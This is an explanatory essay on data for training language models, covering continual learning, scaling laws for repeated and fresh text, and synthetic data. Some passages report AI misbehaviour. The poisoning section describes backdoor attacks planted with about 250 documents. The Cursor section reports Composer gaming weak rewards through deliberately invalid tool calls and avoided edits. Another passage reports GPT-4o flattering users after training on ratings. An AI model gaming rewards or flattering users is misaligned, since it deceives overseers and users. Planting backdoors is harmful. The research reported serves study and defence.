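*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning on five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations that entered production at different times. The machines generate too much sensor data for the company to keep it all and retrain repeatedly. Continual learning reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. This is good evidence that continual learning works on industrial data streams, but the task is narrow and the company eventually finds out whether each prediction was right.

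### What fresh text adds

Language models are worse at predicting new text when their training data is old. In *TiC-LM*, a model was tested on web snapshots taken after its training data ended, by more than three years on average. Its perplexity was about 16% higher than that of a model trained on all the snapshots.

Updating more frequently helped much less. In a run with half as many tokens, Li and colleagues kept the updated model's training data at each point roughly equal in amount to the latest retrained model's. Monthly updates without replay lowered perplexity on current text by only about 1% compared with retraining every two years, and monthly updates with replay gave no advantage.

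Newer text improved general ability only slightly. The model trained only on the May 2013 snapshot scored 48.5 on a set of 22 standard tests of knowledge and language understanding. Further training on all the later snapshots, mixed together, raised the score to 49.9. Training on them month by month gave scores between 48.8 and 50.1. The models were small and the tests don't cover recent events, so newer text may help more for larger models or for questions about recent events. But if the age of the data were holding back general ability, eleven years of newer text should have made a larger difference.

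Experiments in 2026 suggest that updating a model is easier than it had seemed. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports results from further training six open models, with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, on web pages collected after each model's original data ended. All six learned new facts without catastrophic forgetting, and five also improved at recalling older facts. One likely reason is that successive crawls revisit many of the same pages, so the new data repeats some of the old. A curated set of 6 billion tokens worked as well as a broader set of 40 billion, which suggests that choosing the text well matters more than using all of it.

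The order in which data arrives can also be useful, which favours streams. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) trained models on records of 25,000 invented software tools whose details changed over 25 versions. When each tool's recent records came in version order, a model asked about a tool without being told the version gave the latest details 98% of the time, compared with 26% when the same kind of records were shuffled. Models trained in order also needed 14% to 48% fewer steps to learn a later change. Developers can get this benefit without training in real time if they keep the dates in a stored dataset and train on the records in order.

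### Tests before release and poisoned pages

Even if a model forgot nothing when updated, its developer would have to decide whether each new version was safe to release. Laboratories test a model before release, and the results apply to the parameters it had at the time. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that later updates change the same parameters that store what a model learned about refusing harmful requests.

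Updating a model on harmless data can make it less safe. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on a public collection of ordinary instructions. Its rate of harmful answers to a set of harmful requests rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. A developer could repeat automatic tests after every update, but if the model changes every hour, there isn't time to repeat tests that depend on outside experts or weeks of observation.

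Poisoning is a deliberate version of the same problem. An attacker publishes text designed to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Including 250 such documents in the training data made models of every size produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger phrase, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

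The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest and was just as vulnerable, so the size of a stream may not protect a model from poisoned pages. Fine-tuning gave a similar result with a more worrying backdoor, which made a model comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text gradually weakened another backdoor, which switched the model's language, so a continuing stream might undo some attacks. But it would also leave developers less time to find poisoned pages before training on them. With a stored dataset, a developer who discovers an attack can remove the pages before the next run.

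### Learning from users

Ordinary text is enough for pretraining, but it doesn't show whether a model's answer is right. When a chatbot gives advice, the user often leaves without indicating whether it helped.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has found a case where the label is as clear as a click. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer either accepts the suggestion by pressing a key or ignores it. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. They explain the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

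0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor releases a new version, collects users' reactions and trains again every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). They saw fewer bad ones, which is a real improvement, but it came from withholding suggestions that users were likely to reject and needn't mean that the model became better at programming.

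The cycle has to be short because this form of reinforcement learning calculates how to improve a model from the outcomes of that model's own actions. Once the parameters change, the old outcomes come from an earlier version of the model, and the calculation becomes less reliable. Engineers call outcomes from the current version on-policy data. The need for this data has little to do with current events, and a stream of other people's data would not meet it, however quickly it arrived.

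*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Composer trains mostly on simulated tasks, but users are hard to simulate, so Cursor also trains it on real sessions. The label is less direct here and comes from signs such as whether the agent's edit stays in the code and whether the user sends an annoyed reply. A cycle takes about five hours, uses billions of tokens and includes automatic tests before release. In a comparison between versions, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

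A model can also exploit weak labels. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise code it never wrote. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward.

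OpenAI had a similar problem on a larger scale in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o partly using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. Users had been rating how much they liked an answer, which can differ from how good it was.

Cursor uses live data to refine a model that got most of its knowledge from earlier training. According to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 start from Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot pretrained in the usual way. The live data is also far below exabyte scale, since even 10 billion tokens of text per cycle would be only 40 GB.

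### Learning from experience

Cursor's loop is an early, limited version of what *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes for AI in general. Silver and Sutton argue that human data is nearing its limit, and that any fixed method of generating data will produce data that is too easy for the model as it improves. An agent that learns from its own actions avoids this problem because it attempts harder things as it improves, which produces more useful data.

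Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. The checker quickly labelled every attempt correctly, at almost no cost.

For the wider world, Silver and Sutton propose "grounded rewards", measurements of what happened after the agent acted. A health assistant could use the user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a tutor could use exam results. They argue that judgements by human experts are less suitable, because experts who rate a plan in advance will mark down good ideas they don't understand.

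These measurements arrive slowly, and many things affect them. A student may sit the exam months after the lesson, and may pass because of a good teacher rather than the tutor. AlphaProof could try again millions of times, but a tutor gets one result per student per term, and faster data delivery wouldn't shorten the term. Sensors record consequences, so they would be useful for this kind of learning, but only when someone can connect a reading to a particular action by the agent. Most of the world's sensor data has no such connection.

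### Searching instead of retraining

Searching the web gives a chatbot new information without changing its parameters, so the model can't forget what it has already learned. *DYNA* (2026) makes the same point about a similar design, which stores new facts in an external database. A page can be available to the chatbot within minutes of publication, the user can check the source, and the operator can correct an error by changing the page or the index.

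Search doesn't always take less computing power than updating the model. If a model with a trillion active parameters reads 10,000 tokens of search results, this takes about 2 × 10^16 operations. Training the same model on 6 billion tokens of selected new text would take 3.6 × 10^22, equivalent to 1.8 million such searches. A popular chatbot could exceed that number quickly. The advantage of search is that the developer doesn't have to prevent forgetting, repeat the safety tests or hope that the model remembers a fact that may have appeared only once in the new text.

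This calculation also shows that a lack of compute isn't stopping developers from updating their models more often, since the update would take about 0.004% of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. A larger model might need more new text than the small ones in the 2026 experiments, but even a hundred times as much text would take only 0.4%.

Search works best for facts that someone has written down, such as a price, an election result or a change in the law. It's less useful for skills. A programmer who has worked on a system for a year knows which parts tend to break and which colleague to ask, and much of that knowledge isn't written down. Search is also vulnerable to poisoning, because an attacker can publish a page for a model to find.

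### Whether a faster stream would help

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested whether current AI systems can pick up such knowledge on the job. They gave models from the first half of 2026 series of related tasks in six fields, including software engineering and sales forecasting. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names, and scores higher if it needs fewer trial queries. Partway through, the tables change, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. Each system also attempted the tasks with no record of the earlier ones, which gives a measure of learning:

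gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (best possible score − score without)

The best system used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and kept the whole record of earlier tasks in the text the model reads. It gained 25.4%. Special memory software generally did no better. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, keeping the record led to a gain of 20.1%, while one memory system gained 8.6% at over three times the cost. Agents often kept mistaken early conclusions even when the feedback contradicted them.

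The systems in these tests received information immediately and got feedback on their work, so a faster stream could not have helped. They lacked a reliable way to turn experience into better performance. Asawa and colleagues tested only methods that leave the parameters unchanged. Methods that update them might do better, and newer models may have improved too.

The successful experiments also used little data. Each monthly update in *TiC-LM* used about 2.9 billion tokens, or 12 GB of text, an average of 4 KB a second. Larger models would use more, but all the world's new writing amounts to only tens of megabytes a second. Language models therefore seem to need a better learning method, while recommendation systems already have a suitable one and benefit from a faster stream.

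Researchers disagree about how hard it will be to solve continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a survey of opinion from early 2026, quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who predicted a satisfying solution within the year. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that recent work was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks that larger models with more context will produce much the same result without a new method.

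A forum post, *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, argues that models already have excellent memory in their parameters and in the text they can read at once, but no way to move information between the two. If someone builds one, the most useful data stream may be each agent's record of its own work. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 35 MB a day, so a million agents would produce 35 TB a day, or about one thirty-thousandth of an exabyte.

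## How scaling laws tell a shortage of data from a shortage of compute

Language models would gain little from receiving data faster, but they could still gain from a larger supply of fresh text. Developers estimate that gain with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the number of tokens it trains on. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't trained on. It is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a loss of 2.0 corresponds to a perplexity of e^2, or about 7.4.

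### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to the losses of the models behind the 20-to-1 rule:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word isn't always predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on too few tokens. The second term shrinks as N grows and the third shrinks as D grows, each at a rate set by its exponent.

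The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally published for this formula were wrong because their fitting software stopped too early. They implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the 20 that the team had found by two other methods. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the losses from the colours of the dots in a chart and repeated the fit. The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366, and they bring the ratio back to about 20. The corrected formula also explains why Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a larger model.

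| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Doubling Gopher's tokens would have lowered its loss by 0.030, while doubling its parameters would have lowered it by 0.011. Either change would have doubled the compute, so more data was the better use of it. For Chinchilla, both changes lower the loss by about 0.017, so shifting compute from one to the other wouldn't help. In general, a given amount of compute produces the lowest loss when α times the size term equals β times the data term. Because the exponents α and β are nearly equal, limited size and limited data then add about the same amount to the loss.

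*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this balance gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers who overtrain a model therefore depart from it on purpose.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much an exabyte of text would help. Suppose a trillion-parameter model trains on 30 trillion fresh tokens, about as many as the largest disclosed runs of 2026. Its limited size adds 0.032 to the loss, and its limited data adds 0.025. Training it on an exabyte of fresh text instead would remove nearly all of the data term, lowering the loss by 0.024, but would take over 8,000 times as much compute. Making both the model and the dataset five times as large would lower the loss by 0.025 and take 25 times as much compute. These numbers are only illustrative, because they extrapolate the formula far beyond the models it was fitted to. But under any law of this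 form, more data can lower the loss only slightly once the data term is small.

Like the 20-to-1 rule, the formula assumes an unlimited supply of fresh text. Under that assumption, a run can be short of data only if its developer spent too much of the compute on parameters. A scaling law can reveal a real shortage only if it distinguishes fresh tokens from repeated ones.

### What another pass is worth

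Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained over 400 models on restricted datasets. In their best-known comparison, two 8.7-billion-parameter models each processed 178 billion tokens. The model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than the model that never repeated any text.

They kept the Chinchilla formula but replaced D with a smaller number of effective tokens:

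effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. Early repeats are worth almost as much as new data, since three extra passes over a dataset are equivalent to adding new data 2.7 times its size. Later passes add less and less, and a repeated dataset is never worth more than about 16 times its size in unique tokens.

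This result led to the rule of thumb that training on the same data for four epochs does little harm to performance. It was also one reason Villalobos and colleagues moved their forecast of when text would run out to a later date. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that mixing Python code into the training data doubled the number of effective tokens, even when they tested the model only on ordinary language.

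They acknowledged that the formula can't describe a model that gets worse with more passes over the data, because the number of effective tokens never decreases. Some of their models did get worse, including those trained for 44 epochs.

### A fixed dataset with unlimited compute

*Pre-training under infinite compute*, a paper from Stanford, examines training on only 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on computation. With ordinary settings, extra computation soon stopped helping. After too many passes over the text the loss began to rise, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Such models overfit, meaning that they memorise details of the training text instead of learning patterns that also occur in new text.

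Stronger weight decay largely solved this problem. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, which makes a model less likely to store details that are rarely useful. Developers usually set its strength to 0.1, but the best value for the two largest models was 3.2. With this change, the loss kept falling as the models grew. Extrapolating the trend, the researchers estimated that an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model trained the usual way.

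They then trained several models on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Ensembling helps because models that start from different random values learn somewhat different things. Combining large models, strong weight decay and ensembling lowered the estimated limit to 3.17.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* also expresses these gains as savings in data. To reach the same loss, ordinary training would need 2.29 times as many tokens as the method with strong weight decay, and 5.17 times as many as the combined method. Both figures are for infinitely large models. For the best models that the researchers trained, the factors were 2.09 for a single model and 3.75 for an ensemble of five. The savings were similar for datasets of up to 1.6 billion tokens.

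A developer can replace data with compute, but only by using far more compute. Each of the five models had 1.4 billion parameters and made about 16 passes over the text, so the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. Under the 20-to-1 rule, a developer would use only 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP on 200 million tokens. For a dataset of 30 trillion tokens, the same proportions would require about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, or over 3,000 times the compute of GPT-6 Astra. If the 3.75-fold saving did carry over to frontier models, it would postpone the exhaustion of text by about 18 months, assuming datasets kept growing at their past rate.

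Running an ensemble also takes a lot of compute, but this can be avoided. The researchers had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a single model on a mixture of that text and the original data. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best individual model of its size.

They also tested the approach on an existing language model, which they trained further on mathematical text. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The comparison favors the ensemble, because much of its improvement came from updating the parameters after smaller batches of text, and the model trained on the full dataset didn't use these smaller batches.

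### How much a repeated token counts

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, combined the two cases in one law. It covers both a developer with unlimited fresh data and one with a fixed dataset and unlimited compute:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

D is now the number of fresh tokens, and D′ is the number of extra tokens a developer derives from them by repeating or rephrasing text. The factor η is the value of a derived token relative to a fresh one, so a derived token is worth as much as a fresh one when η is 1 and nothing when η is 0.

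To measure η, Qin and colleagues first fitted the Chinchilla formula to models that had made a single pass through their data. For each model trained on repeated or rephrased text, they then found the value of η that made the formula match its loss. The models had 14 million to 600 million parameters and were trained on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens and up to 120 billion derived ones. The experiments used over 250,000 H100 hours.

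They found that η falls as a developer adds more derived tokens, according to this formula:

η = (R*/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R*))

For repetition, r is the number of extra passes over the data. However many passes the model makes, the repeated tokens can never count for more than R* times the fresh ones. For example, if a developer has ten trillion fresh tokens and R* is 2, the dataset can never count as more than thirty trillion tokens.

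| Total passes | Tokens processed (trillions) | Effective tokens (trillions) | Added by the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 17.9 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 30 | 22.6 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 40 | 25.5 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 50 | 27.3 | 1.8 |

Four extra passes bring the total to the equivalent of about 27 trillion fresh tokens, so a repeated token is worth 0.43 of a fresh one on average. The fifth pass takes as much compute as the first but adds the equivalent of less than a fifth as many fresh tokens.

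Muennighoff and colleagues had treated R* as a constant. Qin and colleagues found that it depends on the model size and on the number of fresh tokens per parameter:

R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

For repetition, they estimated that the natural logarithm of K is 10.93, ρ is −0.42 and σ is −0.41. Both exponents are negative, so the ceiling falls as models grow and as they get more data per parameter. The following table applies these estimates to models with 20 fresh tokens per parameter. The last three rows are extrapolations beyond the model sizes they trained.

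| Parameters | Fresh tokens | Ceiling R* |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 280 million | 19 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 4.0 |
| 3 billion | 60 billion | 2.1 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.6 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 0.2 |

On these numbers, the rule of four epochs suits a model with about 3 billion parameters, and larger models should train for fewer epochs. Rephrasing the data loses its value even faster as models grow. It beat repetition for models with fewer than about 50 million parameters, but repetition was better above about 190 million.

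By the central estimates, a larger model gains about as much from repeating a given dataset as a smaller one does, because the two exponents almost cancel when the dataset stays the same, and the formula reduces to roughly D^−0.42 × N^0.01. Qin and colleagues summarise the finding as larger models gaining less from repetition, but the ceiling falls in the table because the datasets grow along with the models. The estimates are uncertain enough that model size could have some effect in either direction.

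This trend, if it continues, is the best support from scaling laws for the view that developers will need more fresh data. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that repetition would stretch about 100 trillion usable tokens to the equivalent of 300 trillion. For a model with 5 trillion parameters trained on those 100 trillion tokens, the formula limits the gain from repetition to 10%, for a total of 110 trillion. Text would then run out a little over a year earlier, in 2027 instead of 2028.

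### Three kinds of shortage

Qin and colleagues use the law to find what limits a model of a given size. They compare its loss with the loss after one pass over the fresh data, the loss it would approach if that data were repeated endlessly, and the loss it would reach with unlimited fresh data.

A run between the first two benchmarks is compute-bound, because more passes over the same text still improve the model. A run between the second and third is data-bound, because more passes no longer help and only new tokens do. A model that has reached the third benchmark is model-bound and can improve only with more parameters.

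The names "compute-bound", "model-bound" and "data-bound" are a little misleading for deciding whether a developer needs more data. A compute-bound run would also benefit from fresh tokens, which improve the model more per operation than repeated ones do. A model-bound run needs a larger model, which takes more compute to train. More compute is of little use only in the data-bound region, and even there a larger model would lower the loss somewhat.

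The size of R* determines how soon a run becomes data-bound. If R* is 19, a developer can make many useful passes over the data before repetition stops helping. Even endless repetition would be worth only a fifth of a pass over fresh data if R* were 0.2, so the compute-bound region almost disappears.

A dataset may be short of one kind of text but not another. Microsoft, for example, repeated its mathematics while leaving ordinary web text unused. Repeating a page of mathematics is worthwhile if it helps more than the unused web page that would take its place, even if it helps less than a fresh page of mathematics would. The scaling-law formulas don't account for this choice because they treat all fresh tokens as equal.

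### When repetition does harm

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, dealt with the case that the earlier formulas leave out, in which another pass makes the model worse. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. The simplest version of their law is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

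As before, U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of extra passes. Repeated tokens count in full in the third term, but each extra pass also adds a penalty for overfitting. P sets the size of the penalty, which is larger for big models and smaller for big datasets. In the measured losses, each extra pass added a larger penalty than the one before, and the fullest version of the law accounts for this increase.

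Lovelace and colleagues tested the law by using it to plan training runs. In one test, they had 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP of compute. They used each of three laws to choose a model, then trained it.

| Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Effective tokens (2023) | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
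| Overfitting penalty (2026) | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The new law also gave the best result in the other two tests. This is stronger evidence than a close fit to existing results, because the tests required using the law to pick a good run in advance.

This result contradicts the advice of Muennighoff and colleagues, who recommended smaller models and more passes over the data. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the earlier law, which Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from Hoffmann's experiments instead of fitting them to their own. The law explained only 71% of the variation among their single-pass models with the borrowed constants, but 99% with constants fitted to those models. Refitting also changed the recommendation to larger models and fewer passes.

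Strong weight decay helped here too. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the penalty P by about 70%. But it made models slightly worse when they trained for a single epoch, so it helps only if a developer has to repeat data. With 250 million unique tokens, the law predicted that strong weight decay would become the better choice above about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. At 10^19 FLOP, it lowered perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3.

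Qin and colleagues adjusted weight decay to suit the amount of repetition, whereas Lovelace and colleagues held it at one of a few fixed values. This difference probably explains why Qin and colleagues did not need a penalty, since a model with well-chosen weight decay can make many passes over the data before it starts to get worse.

Both laws predict that repetition becomes less useful when the model and the dataset grow together, but their predictions differ for small models trained on a lot of data. In Qin and colleagues' formula, repetition becomes less valuable as fresh tokens per parameter increase. In Lovelace and colleagues' simplest formula, more fresh tokens reduce the penalty from repetition faster than they reduce the benefit, so repetition becomes safer. MAI-Thinking-1 had about 860 training tokens per active parameter. For such a model, the first formula predicts that repeating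 the whole dataset would be almost worthless, while the second predicts that it would do little harm and some good. Neither group trained a model close to that size.

### Other ways to get more from the same text

Weight decay is one kind of regularisation, the name for methods that discourage overfitting. Xu, Wu and colleagues tested another in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (June 2026). They trained each model on the original text and on a copy with some tokens hidden at random, so that it couldn't rely too much on exact wording. This lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317, even though the model already used strong weight decay. They estimate that the method has the same effect as having about 1.3 times as much unique data.

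The idea came from diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens in any position instead of always predicting the next one. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reported that these models get more from repeated data than ordinary models. Xu and colleagues reproduced this advantage with weight decay at 0.1, getting a loss of 3.60 for a diffusion model and 3.88 for an ordinary one. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42, so most of the apparent advantage came from poor settings for the ordinary model.

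Training only some of a model's parameters at a time can also make repeated data more useful. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) kept a fixed share of each model's parameters at zero and regularly changed which ones. With half of them at zero, R* rose from 4.4 to 6.9. A mixture of experts doesn't hold parameters at zero in this way.

For ordinary models, R* was 4.4. Muennighoff and colleagues got 15 with the same formula and the same source of web text, but with a different model design and training set-up. A developer therefore can't assume that an R* from a published study applies to another model.

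Repeating data also has diminishing returns outside language. *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (2026) examined models that identify the particles behind sprays of debris in collider data. Training for extra epochs improved these models, but became steadily less efficient than adding new collisions. Particle physicists can simulate more collisions, but people can't quickly write another 30 trillion tokens of good text.

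Fresh data still matters when methods improve, and Xu and colleagues found that its value depends on the size of the model. The Chinchilla formula has separate terms for model size and data, so in it, going from 100 million to 400 million unique tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for every model. In their experiments, larger models gained more because they had the capacity to learn from the additional text, whereas small models couldn't learn everything in even the smaller dataset. Xu and colleagues proposed a formula that links the two terms. When they fitted both formulas to the smaller datasets and predicted the losses for 400 million tokens, the new formula's typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for Chinchilla's.

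This weakens the earlier calculation for an exabyte of text, which used the Chinchilla formula. If the same pattern holds for frontier models, more data could help a very large model more than that formula predicts, and a shortage of fresh text would hurt the largest models most. Training on an exabyte would still take too much compute.

### From small models to the frontier

Within their stated limits, Qin and colleagues could have trained at most a 600-million-parameter model on 150 billion tokens, which takes 5.4 × 10^20 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra took about 1.7 million times as much compute. Whether a scaling law can be extrapolated that far depends on what it is used to predict.

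Scaling laws have been accurate over shorter extrapolations. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a law for particle-physics models that predicted the loss of five larger models to within 1%, though the largest took 113 times as much compute as any model used to fit the law. For language models, *InfoLaw* (2026) describes a law that accounts for data quality and the amount of repetition. Its average error was 0.15% for new data mixtures and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

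Other tests were less successful. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula only to Hoffmann's lower-compute runs, then used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much compute. The formula had described the full set of runs well, but its predictions for the higher-compute runs were noticeably worse. Their own, more detailed law made better predictions, at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs used to fit it.

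Qin and colleagues also fitted their law to models with 14 million and 30 million parameters and used it to predict the losses of models up to 20 times as large. They describe the result as a clean transfer, but the typical error was about 8%. By comparison, four passes over the data instead of one raised the loss by 0.5% in the experiment that suggested repetition does little harm. Including slightly larger models in the fit reduced the error to about 5%, which is still ten times that difference. The direction of the trend is therefore more believable than the exact ceiling for a trillion-parameter model.

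Poor training of small models is one source of error in scaling laws. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that a scaling law held even for models with 4 million parameters, provided that they chose the training settings carefully. The law was accurate when they tried 256 combinations of settings for each model size, but they saw no regular pattern when they tried only four. Larger models were much less sensitive to the choice of settings.

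Even with careful training, small models provide very little information about E, the loss that no model can avoid. Lourie and colleagues repeated the same fit on separate samples of runs. The resulting curves agreed near the measured models but diverged at larger scales, mostly because their estimates of E differed. Published estimates vary even more. Besiroglu and colleagues put E at 1.82, Qin and colleagues at 1.35, and Xu and colleagues at 0.31. The studies used different texts and divided them into tokens differently, which explains only some of the variation. The value matters because more data and compute can reduce a model's loss only as far as E.

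Experiments on the choice of data are especially hard to scale up. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the best mixture of a small, high-quality dataset and ordinary web text for a model with 1.17 billion parameters, using test runs a sixteenth as long as the planned one. The predicted share of web text was 85 percentage points too low because the short runs ended before the model had repeated the small dataset many times. With the same mixture, the full run would have repeated it too often.

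Zhou and colleagues largely fixed this by shrinking the high-quality dataset to a sixteenth of its size as well, so that the short run repeated it as often as the full run would. The error fell to 10 points. Developers who rely on small experiments without this correction may repeat their best data too many times and then conclude that they need more of it.

Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the relationship between training compute and performance has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but might not hold at scales beyond those tried so far. They also warn that a lower loss doesn't necessarily make a product more valuable. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as scaling laws predicted.

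Loss is still a good guide to ability as long as the data comes from the same source. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, models with the same loss did about equally well on other language tests, whether they had trained on fresh, repeated or rephrased text. Lourie and colleagues caution that this relationship no longer holds when a developer changes the data itself. A scaling law for web text therefore can't be used to calculate how many tokens of doorbell video are worth one token of text. To find out, a developer would have to train models on both and compare what they can do.

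## Synthetic data and reinforcement learning as substitutes for collected data

Repeating text is the simplest way to use spare compute when fresh text runs short, but each pass helps less than the one before. Developers can also use compute to make new training data. A language model can rewrite existing documents in other forms for a new model to train on. A model can also attempt tasks whose answers a computer can check, and learn from its successes and failures.

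### Rewriting web pages

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, showed that a fairly small model can do the rewriting. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model passages from C4 and asked it to paraphrase them in styles such as Wikipedia's or a question-and-answer format. They kept passages under 300 tokens because the model often lost information from longer ones. Then they trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on equal amounts of original and rewritten text, keeping the originals so that the models would still learn to handle typos and clumsy writing.

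Training was about three times as fast. A model trained on half of C4 and its paraphrases averaged 49.4% on eight general tests, compared with 47.3% for a model trained on all of C4.

Paraphrases add few facts, so the improvement must come mostly from how they present the facts. *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) tested two explanations with 1-billion-parameter models. One is that rewriting packs more information into each token. Training on web text plus plain summaries of it scored 46.7%, against 45.5% for training on the same web text twice. The other is that people mostly use models in conversation, while conversations make up less than 4% of web text. Raising that share to half with real conversations added only 0.9 points. A recipe that combined many formats scored 50.4%, so variety seems to matter more than either effect alone.

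*BeyondWeb* also describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 40% rewritten text. After 23 billion tokens, it matched the accuracy that a model trained on ordinary web text reached after 180 billion, a 7.7-fold speed-up. However, the ordinary text was lightly filtered, while the rewritten pages came from a high-quality selection. Against a strong rival synthetic dataset, the speed-up was 2.7-fold. DatologyAI, which produced the work, sells data curation, so independent tests are stronger evidence.

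Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran such a test at Meta in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. With larger amounts of data, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times as fast as models trained on web text alone. The web text was unfiltered, so a developer with a well-filtered dataset should again expect a smaller speed-up. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training only on textbooks that a model wrote from outlines was clearly worse.

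*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) also found that rewritten text needs to be mixed with original text. Models trained only on web pages rewritten as tutorials scored 12.3 on a set of 12 tests, compared with 14.3 for models trained on an equal mixture of tutorials and original pages, and 13.8 for models trained on the best ordinary web dataset. Rewritten text improved the models' reading comprehension and factual knowledge but weakened their common sense, which the original pages partly restored.

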